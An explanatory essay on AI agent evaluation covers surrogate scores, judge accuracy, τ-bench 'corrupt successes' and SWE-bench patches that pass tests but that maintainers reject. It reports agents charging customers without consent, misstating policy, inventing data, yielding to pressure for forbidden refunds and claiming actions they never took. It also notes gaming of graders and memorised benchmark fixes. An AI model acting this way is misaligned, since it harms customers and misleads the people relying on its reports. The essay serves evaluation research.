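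Subtracting the known error variances before calculating R² corrects for measurement noise. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal in each measurement, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. The corrected estimate can be too high if the score and the outcome come from the same user sessions, because their errors are then likely to be related. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it averaged 0.98 when the true R² was 0.60.

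More data reduce random error, but they do not help with a grader that treats the two versions differently. A grader's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. With a true success rate of p:

measured success rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

In a second invented example, an update lowers an agent's true success rate from 60% to 55%. On the old version, a model judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each. The new version writes more persuasive closing messages, so the judge's sensitivity rises to 0.95 but its specificity drops to 0.75.

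| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 55% |
| True successes passed, as a share of all attempts | 54% | 52.25% |
| Failures passed, as a share of all attempts | 4% | 11.25% |
| **Measured success rate** | **58%** | **63.5%** |

The score goes up by 5.5 points while the agent gets 5 points worse. If the judge had been as accurate on the new version as on the old one, it would have measured a fall from 58% to 54%, which is in the right direction and only slightly too small. Schultzberg shows that when accuracy is the same on both versions, the measured effect is always the true effect multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. Even a small difference in accuracy can reverse the measured effect. In Schultzberg's example, a judge that is three percentage points less sensitive to the new version measures a real gain of 2 points as a loss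 of 0.25 points.

Running more tasks would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. The team needs people to label samples of output from both versions, not just the old one, so that it can estimate the judge's accuracy on each and correct the success rates for the judge's errors. The corrected rate for the new version is (0.635 − 0.25) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.55.

### Ship, test or kill

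Once a team has used past changes to estimate how the score relates to the outcome, it can set two thresholds. It ships a change if the score rises enough that the probability of the change not helping users, or harming them, is at most some limit, such as 10%. It drops a change if the probability of it helping users is at most 10%. It runs an A/B test on any change that falls in between.

Schultzberg derives the thresholds by assuming that the true effects and the errors follow normal distributions. For the imaginary support agent, each extra point on the score predicts about 0.09 points on the outcome, the share of customers whose problem is really solved. A measured gain of 2.94 points predicts an outcome gain of about 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. Zero is 1.28 standard deviations below that prediction, so the chance of no benefit is 10%. The team therefore ships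 a change if its measured effect on the score is above 2.94 points and kills it if the effect is below −3.02.

The rule settles fewer cases than one might expect:

| True R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

These figures depend on the example's other settings, including that the average change barely helps users, and assume that the team knows the true relationship. Schultzberg simulated teams that set a 5% limit and had to estimate the relationship from 100 past changes. One in five ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit. This kind of rule also limits only how often a shipped change fails to help, not how much damage it does. It counts a change that slightly annoys customers the same as one that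 deletes their accounts, as a success rate would.

Past changes must also be comparable with the next one. Suppose edits to an agent's instructions tend to lower both the score and the outcome, while switching to a better model tends to raise both. The two groups form a rising line when plotted together, even if changes in the score don't predict changes in the outcome within either group. Schultzberg gives a case in which two groups that each have an R² of zero have a combined R² of 0.81. Comparing benchmark scores with human preferences across very different models is an extreme case of this problem. A benchmark that correctly ranks a weak model below a strong one may be useless for judging whether a new sentence in a prompt helps.

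After a team adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes between the two thresholds, so it stops collecting evidence on whether the largest gains in the score still help users. Schultzberg simulated a team whose large gains stopped helping users partway through, as they might if developers had found ways to raise the score without improving the product. The share of shipped changes that did not help rose to 31%, against a limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of simulation runs.

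Schultzberg's solution is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that the team would otherwise ship without an A/B test. Auditing 40% of these changes caught the problem in 96% of runs. This gives up some of the savings, but the test can run while most users have the new version. CAST was in effect an audit of this kind, since it tested drugs that doctors were already prescribing because they improved the surrogate.

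### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the whole procedure on public data from Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. Exclusions left 183 pairs of headlines, each from a separate experiment. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get from the article, without withholding the point to make them click.

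The ratings and clicks were both measured fairly precisely, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise can't explain the weak relationship between them (corrected R² = 0.023). At 10% risk, the rule would have shipped a headline only if its rating were 134 points higher, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have gone to an A/B test. Across ten narrower classes of headline, the highest R² was 0.15, but each class had only 9 to 27 pairs.

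This is weak evidence against model judges in general. The judge rated informativeness while the readers' clicks measured curiosity, and a headline may attract more clicks because it withholds the point. Schultzberg chose this mismatch to show that a precise score can be useless for predicting an outcome, and that the rule then does not rely on it. The data also concern headlines, not agents, and the paper includes no comparable public collection of changes to agents.

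*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used the Upworthy data to test language models as substitutes for human readers. The models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people. Calibrating the responses against human ones closed the gap, but calibration requires running an experiment with people first.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

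An agent's behaviour can depend on how people measure it, whereas encainide acted on the heart in the same way whether or not anyone counted extra beats. Developers train agents and choose between versions using their scores, and an agent may act differently if it can tell how its work will be graded. Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Training against the score may break that assumption, because it favours any new way of raising the score, including ways that do nothing for users. Even without training, a team may keep revising a change until it just clears the threshold, where the risk is highest. Medicine has some of this problem too, since drug companies select compounds that improve surrogates and doctors adjust treatment in response to them, but the compound stays the same after the trial.

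*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that users adapt their prompts to the model, so a benchmark with fixed prompts and a live A/B test estimate different things and may rank two models differently.

The other difficulty is deciding what the true endpoint is. CAST could count deaths, which are a clear endpoint. Schultzberg mentions engagement, revenue and the share of problems solved as outcomes for AI products, but each is a stand-in for something else. The imaginary support agent gets credit if the customer doesn't contact the company again within seven days, even if the customer has given up. A coding agent's user may want code that works today, while the colleague who maintains it wants code that is easy to change next year.

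Even in healthcare, what a benchmark measures can be far from the outcome people care about. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a randomised trial in which language models identified 95% of medical conditions when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Members of the public who consulted the models identified 34%, no better than people without them. Raman and colleagues attribute 31 points of the 61-point gap to features of real use that a better benchmark could reproduce, such as questions in patients' own words and conversations with several turns. They attribute the other 30 points to what people did with the advice, which no benchmark can measure without studying people.

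Users can also accept a system's work when it does not improve outcomes. Raman and colleagues describe another study, in which health workers preferred notes written with a language model's help and reconsidered their diagnoses because of its advice. The model did not make them better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

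## Customer service agents that finish the task but break the rules

Companies have written rules for how staff must handle refunds, cancellations and complaints, so an outsider can check whether an AI agent followed them while reaching the right result. τ-bench, the benchmark with Mei Davis and her water bottle, suits this kind of check because the agent gets a policy document for an airline or an online shop, along with tools for reading and changing the database. The simulated customer follows a script hidden from the agent, which sometimes includes instructions to lie or keep arguing.

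The grader's check of the final database doesn't show whether the agent described the policy correctly or got the customer's consent before taking money. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such failures in attempts that τ-bench had passed. In one, a customer called Omar Rossi wanted to upgrade from basic economy to economy. The model Mistral-Large-3 told him this would cost $69, without looking up the fare. He agreed, but the booking tool took $209 from his gift card, and the model mentioned the $209 only afterwards. The attempt passed because the upgrade and the gift card used matched the expected result.

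### Four comparisons and a gate

Cao and colleagues compare what an agent read, what it told the customer and what it did.

| Check | What it compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Data the agent retrieved and data it stated | Kimi-K2-Thinking said a connecting flight left at 5 pm when the record showed 11 pm |
| Policy faithfulness | The policy and the agent's statements about it | Kimi-K2-Thinking described a 48-hour free cancellation window that does not exist |
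| Policy compliance | The policy and the agent's actions | GPT-5 handed customers to a human colleague when the policy gave no reason to |
| Execution consistency | The agent's claims and its actions | A customer confirmed a cancellation and GPT-5 never carried it out |

Two more checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered direct questions. Every check gives a 1 or a 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict. The gated result is their product:

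gated success = benchmark pass × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × respect for wishes × questions answered

One violation therefore turns a pass into a failure.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all released in the second half of 2025. Each model attempted every task four times, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer. GPT-5 was also the model judge, which read the policy, the correct solution and the whole transcript, and marked each check.

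| | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail success rate | 79% | 61% | 68% |
| Retail gated success rate | 58% | 27% | 16% |
| **Corrupt share of retail passes** | **27%** | **56%** | **76%** |
| Airline success rate | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Airline gated success rate | 44% | 30% | 9% |
| **Corrupt share of airline passes** | **27%** | **38%** | **78%** |

The corrupt share is the drop in the success rate divided by the original rate. For GPT-5 on the airline tasks, this is (0.60 − 0.44) / 0.60, or 27%. The raw counts give the same result. GPT-5 attempted each of the 50 tasks four times and passed 120 of the 200 attempts. The judge flagged 32 of those passes, which leaves 88 clean passes, or 44% of all attempts.

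In retail, the gate reverses the order of two models. Mistral-Large-3 has a higher success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% to 61%, but Kimi-K2-Thinking leads by 27% to 16% when only clean passes count. The gate also greatly reduces pass^4, the probability that all four attempts at a task succeed. GPT-5's retail figure falls from 58% to 24%, and that 24% is the best gated pass^4 of any model in either domain.

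### What each model gets wrong

Cao and colleagues then read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged. GPT-5 most often acted against the policy (13 of its 37 violations) or misstated it (11). In one attempt, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, and transferred her to a human colleague with a note calling her a Gold member. The database was unchanged, so the attempt passed, but a colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

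Kimi-K2-Thinking's most common violation was misstating the policy, which it did in 22 of 46 cases. It also repeatedly offered customers a refund to a travel certificate, which the booking tool doesn't allow. When the tool rejected the refund, the model sent the money to a gift card without asking the customer again.

Neither Mistral-Large-3 nor GPT-5 had one clearly characteristic fault. Mistral-Large-3 most often gave customers false data (27 of 95 violations), for example by inventing a flight, HAT385, without running a search, but it also misstated the policy 25 times and broke it 23 times. GPT-5's two most common violations were only two cases apart. The models differ much more clearly in how often they broke rules. The judge flagged 63 of Mistral-Large-3's 80 airline passes.

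### Tasks with the wrong answer

τ-bench has faults of its own. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models on the 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and that more capable agents failed relatively more often, since both patterns suggest a mistake in the answer key. After using two model judges to widen the search, they checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine tasks the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, in eight the customer's instructions are ambiguous, and in eight the database or the grading is wrong.

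Removing these tasks raised the models' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Since there are as many sound tasks as faulty ones, the average on the faulty ones must have been about 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Some of the rise was inevitable, because the search began with tasks that agents failed, and removing hard tasks always raises an average. But the faults are specific enough to check. In one of *PolicyBank*'s airline examples, the answer key gives a $50 certificate to a customer who complains about a delay, although the policy allows such compensation only when the customer changes or cancels the booking.

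Reviewers don't fully agree on which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24, of which 20 were also on Kirgis and colleagues' list. The benchmark's owner, Sierra, later revised the tasks, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found substantive changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks between the June 2025 and March 2026 versions. The policy document was identical in both versions. The tasks are not easy even with corrected answers. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), GPT-5.2 had a success rate of 61.2% on a corrected set.

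### Whether faulty tasks create corrupt successes

If a task's answer key breaks the policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy too, and a judge who reads the policy will flag that pass as corrupt. An agent that follows the policy fails, so its run isn't counted among the passes. Both effects raise the share of passes flagged as corrupt.

The answer key probably required some of the actions that Cao and colleagues flagged. For example, they flagged Mistral-Large-3 for changing a destination from LaGuardia to JFK and for cancelling a booking for an ineligible reason. Both attempts passed, so if the model really made these changes in the database, the answer key must have required them.

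The simulated customer also causes problems. In one task, Sophia Taylor had a family emergency and wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered to book her a new flight. She accepted in the same message that ended the conversation, so GPT-5 couldn't make the booking, but the judge marked it down for this anyway. If it had booked the flight, the grader would have failed the attempt, because the answer key allows no change to the database. Cao and colleagues still count this as a corrupt success because GPT-5 had earlier tried to transfer her to a colleague after she refused a transfer. They attribute four of Mistral-Large-3's 14 failures of execution consistency to the way the simulation ends.

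Cao and colleagues used a later version of the benchmark with different task numbers, so the 25 faulty tasks cannot simply be subtracted from these results. But the faults would have to be very common to explain the result. Even if they accounted for half the flagged airline passes, discarding those attempts would still leave GPT-5 with 16 corrupt passes out of 104 (15%) and Mistral-Large-3 with 32 out of 49 (65%).

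### The passes nobody read

The manual check confirmed 124 of the 131 flagged passes, or 95%. The judge was therefore seldom wrong when it flagged a pass, but the check doesn't show how many violations it missed, because Cao and colleagues did not read the other 165 airline passes, which the judge had cleared. If one in ten of GPT-5's 88 cleared passes contained a violation, GPT-5's corrupt share would be about 34% instead of 27%. The paper's two other tests of the judge, a spot check of 150 verdicts and a comparison with the list of correct actions, also concern errors that the judge had reported.

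Missed violations could also distort the ranking. GPT-5 judged its own transcripts alongside those of two competitors, and a model may miss the kind of mistake it makes itself. People could check for this by reading a random sample of cleared passes from each model, without knowing which model produced them.

The labels for individual violations are less reliable than the totals. GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 both told Sophia Taylor that she couldn't add travel insurance after booking. Cao and colleagues label this a correct refusal by GPT-5 but an invented restriction by Mistral-Large-3. They also say Mistral-Large-3 made up the $131 it gave as Omar Rossi's original fare, because he had paid $161. But the new fare was $340 and the charge was $209, the difference between $340 and $131, so the booking system evidently used $131 too. Neither label affects the verdict, since both of Mistral-Large-3's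 attempts contained other violations.

### An agent that does nothing

An agent can pass many of τ-bench's airline tasks by doing nothing. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% they cite for an agent built on GPT-4o. Many of the customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In those tasks the database should stay unchanged, and an agent that does nothing leaves it unchanged. *Veritas* (2026) counted 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor, whose reference solution makes no change to the database.

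Repeating the test doesn't lower the score of an agent that does nothing, because it passes the same tasks every time. Its pass^5 would also be 38%, compared with the average of 20.8% for the 13 models that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

The same weakness explains some of the corrupt successes. Mistral-Large-3 agreed to cancel Sophia Taylor's ticket and give her a $100 certificate, neither of which the policy allowed. It passed because the conversation ended before it could do either. Process checks are an improvement here. Cao and colleagues' gate caught Mistral-Large-3's false promises, and it would also fail an agent that sent empty replies to a customer's questions.

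### Customers who argue

In 13 of the 25 airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound, the simulated customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. The researchers used a model judge to count how often each agent gave in. An attempt counted only if the customer pressed for an exception and the agent then took the forbidden action or committed to it, so the count excludes forbidden actions that the agent took without pressure.

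On this test, GPT-4 Turbo, released in April 2024, gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, released a year later, although the two had similar pass^5. An unauthorised refund changes the database, so the grader would normally fail the attempt. The models therefore differed mostly in how they failed, which is a separate problem from corrupt success. Pass^5 hides the difference between them because it credits a task only if all five attempts succeed. An agent that gives a forbidden refund every time scores zero on the task, the same score as one that mishandles a booking once.

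Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some models would do far worse with real customers, because customers would soon learn that arguing works. That is plausible, but they tested only simulated customers, and both models are now old. An airline could get better evidence by adding pressure to every task and recording the cost of each concession.

### Whether every violation should count

The case for a strict gate is that averaging scores would let an agent make up for an unauthorised charge by being polite and quick. A harmless violation may also signal a dangerous habit. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check because the caller has offered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so no harm follows, but someone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

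But the gate gives minor and serious violations the same zero. Kimi-K2-Thinking got a zero for telling a customer that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning that passengers can upgrade to a better cabin. Mistral-Large-3 got a zero for charging Omar Rossi $140 more than he had agreed to. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by risk. When Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the severity of violations on τ-bench, it rated most low or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. A company could reasonably disqualify any attempt with an unauthorised charge or a disclosure of private data, and report the rate of minor misstatements separately.

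A gated success rate also depends on how many checks the gate contains. An agent that passes each of six independent checks 95% of the time passes all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). About 26% of its successes would then count as corrupt, close to GPT-5's figure, even though it does well on every check. The rate also depends on which checks the gate contains. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies its gate to command-line tasks, and one of the checks is whether the result holds up over five runs. Claude Opus 5.5 kept 27 of its 47 passes and a model listed as GPT-Sol kept 2 of 19. These figures can't be compared with Cao and colleagues' as if both measured the same kind of honesty.

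### The same request, a different answer

An airline that approves a refund for one customer and refuses it to another in the same position may face complaints or a lawsuit. Rabanser and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency in 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on the 26 airline tasks that the Amazon team had not flagged. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words. If p is the share of a task's runs that pass, then:

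outcome consistency = the mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs pass or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if it is three to two. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success, so the agent that does nothing would get a perfect score, and the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. With only five runs, it also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that passes each run with probability one half will score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

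Even so, consistency was low across the models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Removing the 24 faulty tasks from the set of 50 raised accuracy but did not reliably improve consistency, so faulty tasks do not explain the low consistency.

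Over the two years of releases, a broader reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench, though more slowly than accuracy. The score measures how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, and how well its stated confidence matches its results. For most models on τ-bench, stated confidence gave no indication of which attempts had succeeded, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. Stated confidence would therefore have been little help to a manager who wanted to send only the doubtful cases to human staff.

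### Newer models

Rabanser and colleagues found markedly fewer violations among the most recent models in their study, so Cao and colleagues' rates may be too high for current agents. But newer benchmarks still find violations. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921 (28%). The most common violation was acting without a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those, compared with only 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Counting rule-breaking changed the rankings here too, moving Kimi K3 from fourth to a tie for seventh.

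Claude Opus 5 did much better on *BizAgentBench* (2026), which covers long business tasks. It met every requirement in 32 of 50 runs (64%) and broke a process or protection rule in only two. Even if it reached its goal in both of those, only 2 of 34 completed tasks (6%) would be corrupt. The corrupt share therefore depends on the rules as well as the model. An agent that follows business procedures may still break rules on patient consent, so a hospital would need to test it under its own rules.

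An agent's tools also affect its behaviour. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on a version of τ-bench in which two customers could match the same request. The benchmark's lookup tool returned only one record, and both models changed the wrong customer's account. In another test of five agents with a different simulated customer, such silent changes occurred in 10 to 15% of conversations, and in none when the tool returned every match.

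## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

Software projects leave many of their standards for new code unwritten. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, apply those standards when they review a pull request, which is a proposed change (a patch) submitted for approval. They check whether the patch works, whether it fits the rest of the code, and whether other people will be able to maintain it. The best-known coding benchmarks use automated tests instead of this review.

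### How the tests grade a patch

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a report of a bug or missing feature) that a developer has already resolved. The agent gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It does not see the tests, which check whether its patch solves the problem without breaking anything else.

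The tests come from the original developer's pull request, so they sometimes check for that developer's solution. One issue in the machine-learning library scikit-learn is about a function that ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the code warns that the setting is deprecated, in wording the developers settled on during a discussion the agent can't read. To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers for each, and discarded any task that even one reviewer considered seriously flawed. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark.

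The reviewers mainly judged whether a correct patch would be evaluated fairly, which is a different question from whether a maintainer would want every patch that passes the tests.

### What four maintainers thought of the patches

In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a comparison of whether patches pass the tests, which is a stand-in for quality, with whether maintainers would merge them into the project, which is closer to the real goal. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks.

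The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between 2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a check on the tests. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%, or about 32. METR used this figure as its baseline and divided the agents' scores by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. A patch that failed the tests counted as rejected.

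After this adjustment, the test success rate averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after dividing by 0.68. METR summarises this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the patches that pass. On these averages, the rejected share is a little over 40% with the adjustment and about 60% without it.

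Dividing by 68% assumes that maintainers reject about a third of good patches but never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the agents' adjusted scores are too high. The baseline also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty, but even 16 points is a large gap.

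METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met it, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, pytest's figure may reflect either a strict reviewer or a strict project.

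The gap looks even larger when METR converts it into task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passes the tests half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but maintainers would accept its code half the time only on tasks that take about 8 minutes. These estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' scores (standard error 5.5). Leaving out GPT-5 cuts the difference to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn alone the gap shrank.

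### Similar pass rates, different faults

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, GPT-5 on 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63. These scores hardly distinguish the models, but maintainers rejected their code for different reasons. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality, a category that covers verbose code and disregard for the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. The results therefore do not meet Prentice's fourth condition, which requires a pass to carry the same information whichever system produced it.

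The maintainers' yes-or-no decision can hide progress too. They accepted barely more patches from Opus 4 than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But many of the attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, METR's mildest category of failure. Someone willing to tidy up a working patch would have found Opus 4 more useful. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue.

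A team choosing between versions of an agent needs to know how well a gain in the test score predicts a gain in acceptable patches, and five models are far too few to estimate this. METR's result is mainly about the level of the scores. A 60% success rate does not mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues unaided.

### One attempt and no feedback

METR does not conclude that the agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style faults.

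The review differed from real code review in ways that could bias it in either direction. The maintainers could not run the automated checks they normally rely on. They may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and this would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although projects often expect a patch to include them.

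That requirement mattered in a smaller METR study from August 2025, the forerunner of this one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 points). METR staff read 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly do what the issue required.

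The staff guessed that a passing patch would take 26 minutes to fix, on average, while the original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each of the reviewed tasks. If that guess is about right, a patch that no maintainer would merge unchanged could still save time, as long as reading it didn't take too long.

Projects accept agents' patches more often in ordinary use. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written on GitHub, and projects had merged 71.48% of them. This is compatible with METR's result, because developers can choose which jobs to give an agent and can have the patch revised before or after they submit it. The mix of work also differs, since projects merged 84% of documentation changes, which are rare in SWE-bench.

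### Merging as another surrogate

A maintainer's decision is also an imperfect measure of a patch's quality. Of the 8,106 fixes by agents in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), some went unmerged because tests failed or the repair was incomplete, but others went unmerged because of workflow and timing.

Maintainers also merge patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed code before and after 30 merged patches in which agents had tried to make software faster. Eighteen sped up the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down. Many of the patches came with tests, but in 17 of 28 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the patch achieved anything. Fourteen of the 30 patches changed the software's behaviour in a way that the description didn't mention.

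METR therefore compares two imperfect measures of what users need, passing tests and maintainers' approval, of which the second is closer. Maintainers can notice clumsy code that the tests ignore, but they may not realize from reading a function that it is slow.

### Tests that reject good patches

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only one specific implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code-checking tool pylint import a function called "get_annotation", which the issue doesn't mention,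 so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something that wasn't in the task description. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

OpenAI also found that models from several companies could recite parts of the published fixes from memory. This is related to the problem of agents looking up the answer during a task.

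About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. This complicates METR's comparison, which relies on the assumption that any patch that fails the tests is bad. METR checked this assumption on the 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. But it had not chosen those patches at random.

Unfair tests could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Suppose that 16% of METR's tasks were faulty in this way, that the agents failed all of them only because of the tests, and that maintainers would have accepted those patches as often as the ones that passed. Under these rough assumptions, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15.

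### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Its developer, Scale AI, says that it has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and that the 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code. Within eight months the best success rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

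An automated filter first read the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. These went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%.

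The faults can make scores too low or too high. A correct patch can fail because the tests require unstated details, the prompt leaves out a requirement, or the prompt points to the wrong behaviour. An incomplete patch can pass because the tests cover too little of the request. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

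Even the higher figure may be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail. The filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have been better at finding unfair tests, which cause puzzling failures, than weak tests, which may just make a task look easy.

The broken tasks also make the top score hard to interpret. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks are sound by the agent-assisted count and 482 by the engineers' count. The top model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks on the first count, or 105 on the second. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 and 69 tasks respectively, so they can't explain all of these passes. In the rest, the model satisfied a test that was too strict or didn't match the prompt. It may have guessed well from the project's conventions or known the original fix. The Decoder's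 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new, purpose-built benchmarks written by experienced developers. It pointed out that tests from a pull request exist to validate one specific change.

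### Benchmarks written by maintainers

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where some tasks have very detailed instructions. One task is to write a faster version of a graph library, and the instructions specify which cases the hidden tests cover and how large the speedup must be (at least 5,000 times). This detail keeps agents from failing on requirements they weren't given, but the results can't show whether an agent would have worked out the requirements itself.

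FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) cites METR's experiments as one reason for building it. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided the grading criteria into blocking and non-blocking ones. A patch that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

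Some criteria check for faults that ordinary tests miss. One requires any tests the agent writes to fail on the old code, which would have exposed the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*. Others limit which files the agent may change or use a model to judge the code's style. Another model adapts the tests to the agent's code before they run, so that valid patches aren't rejected because of a function's name.

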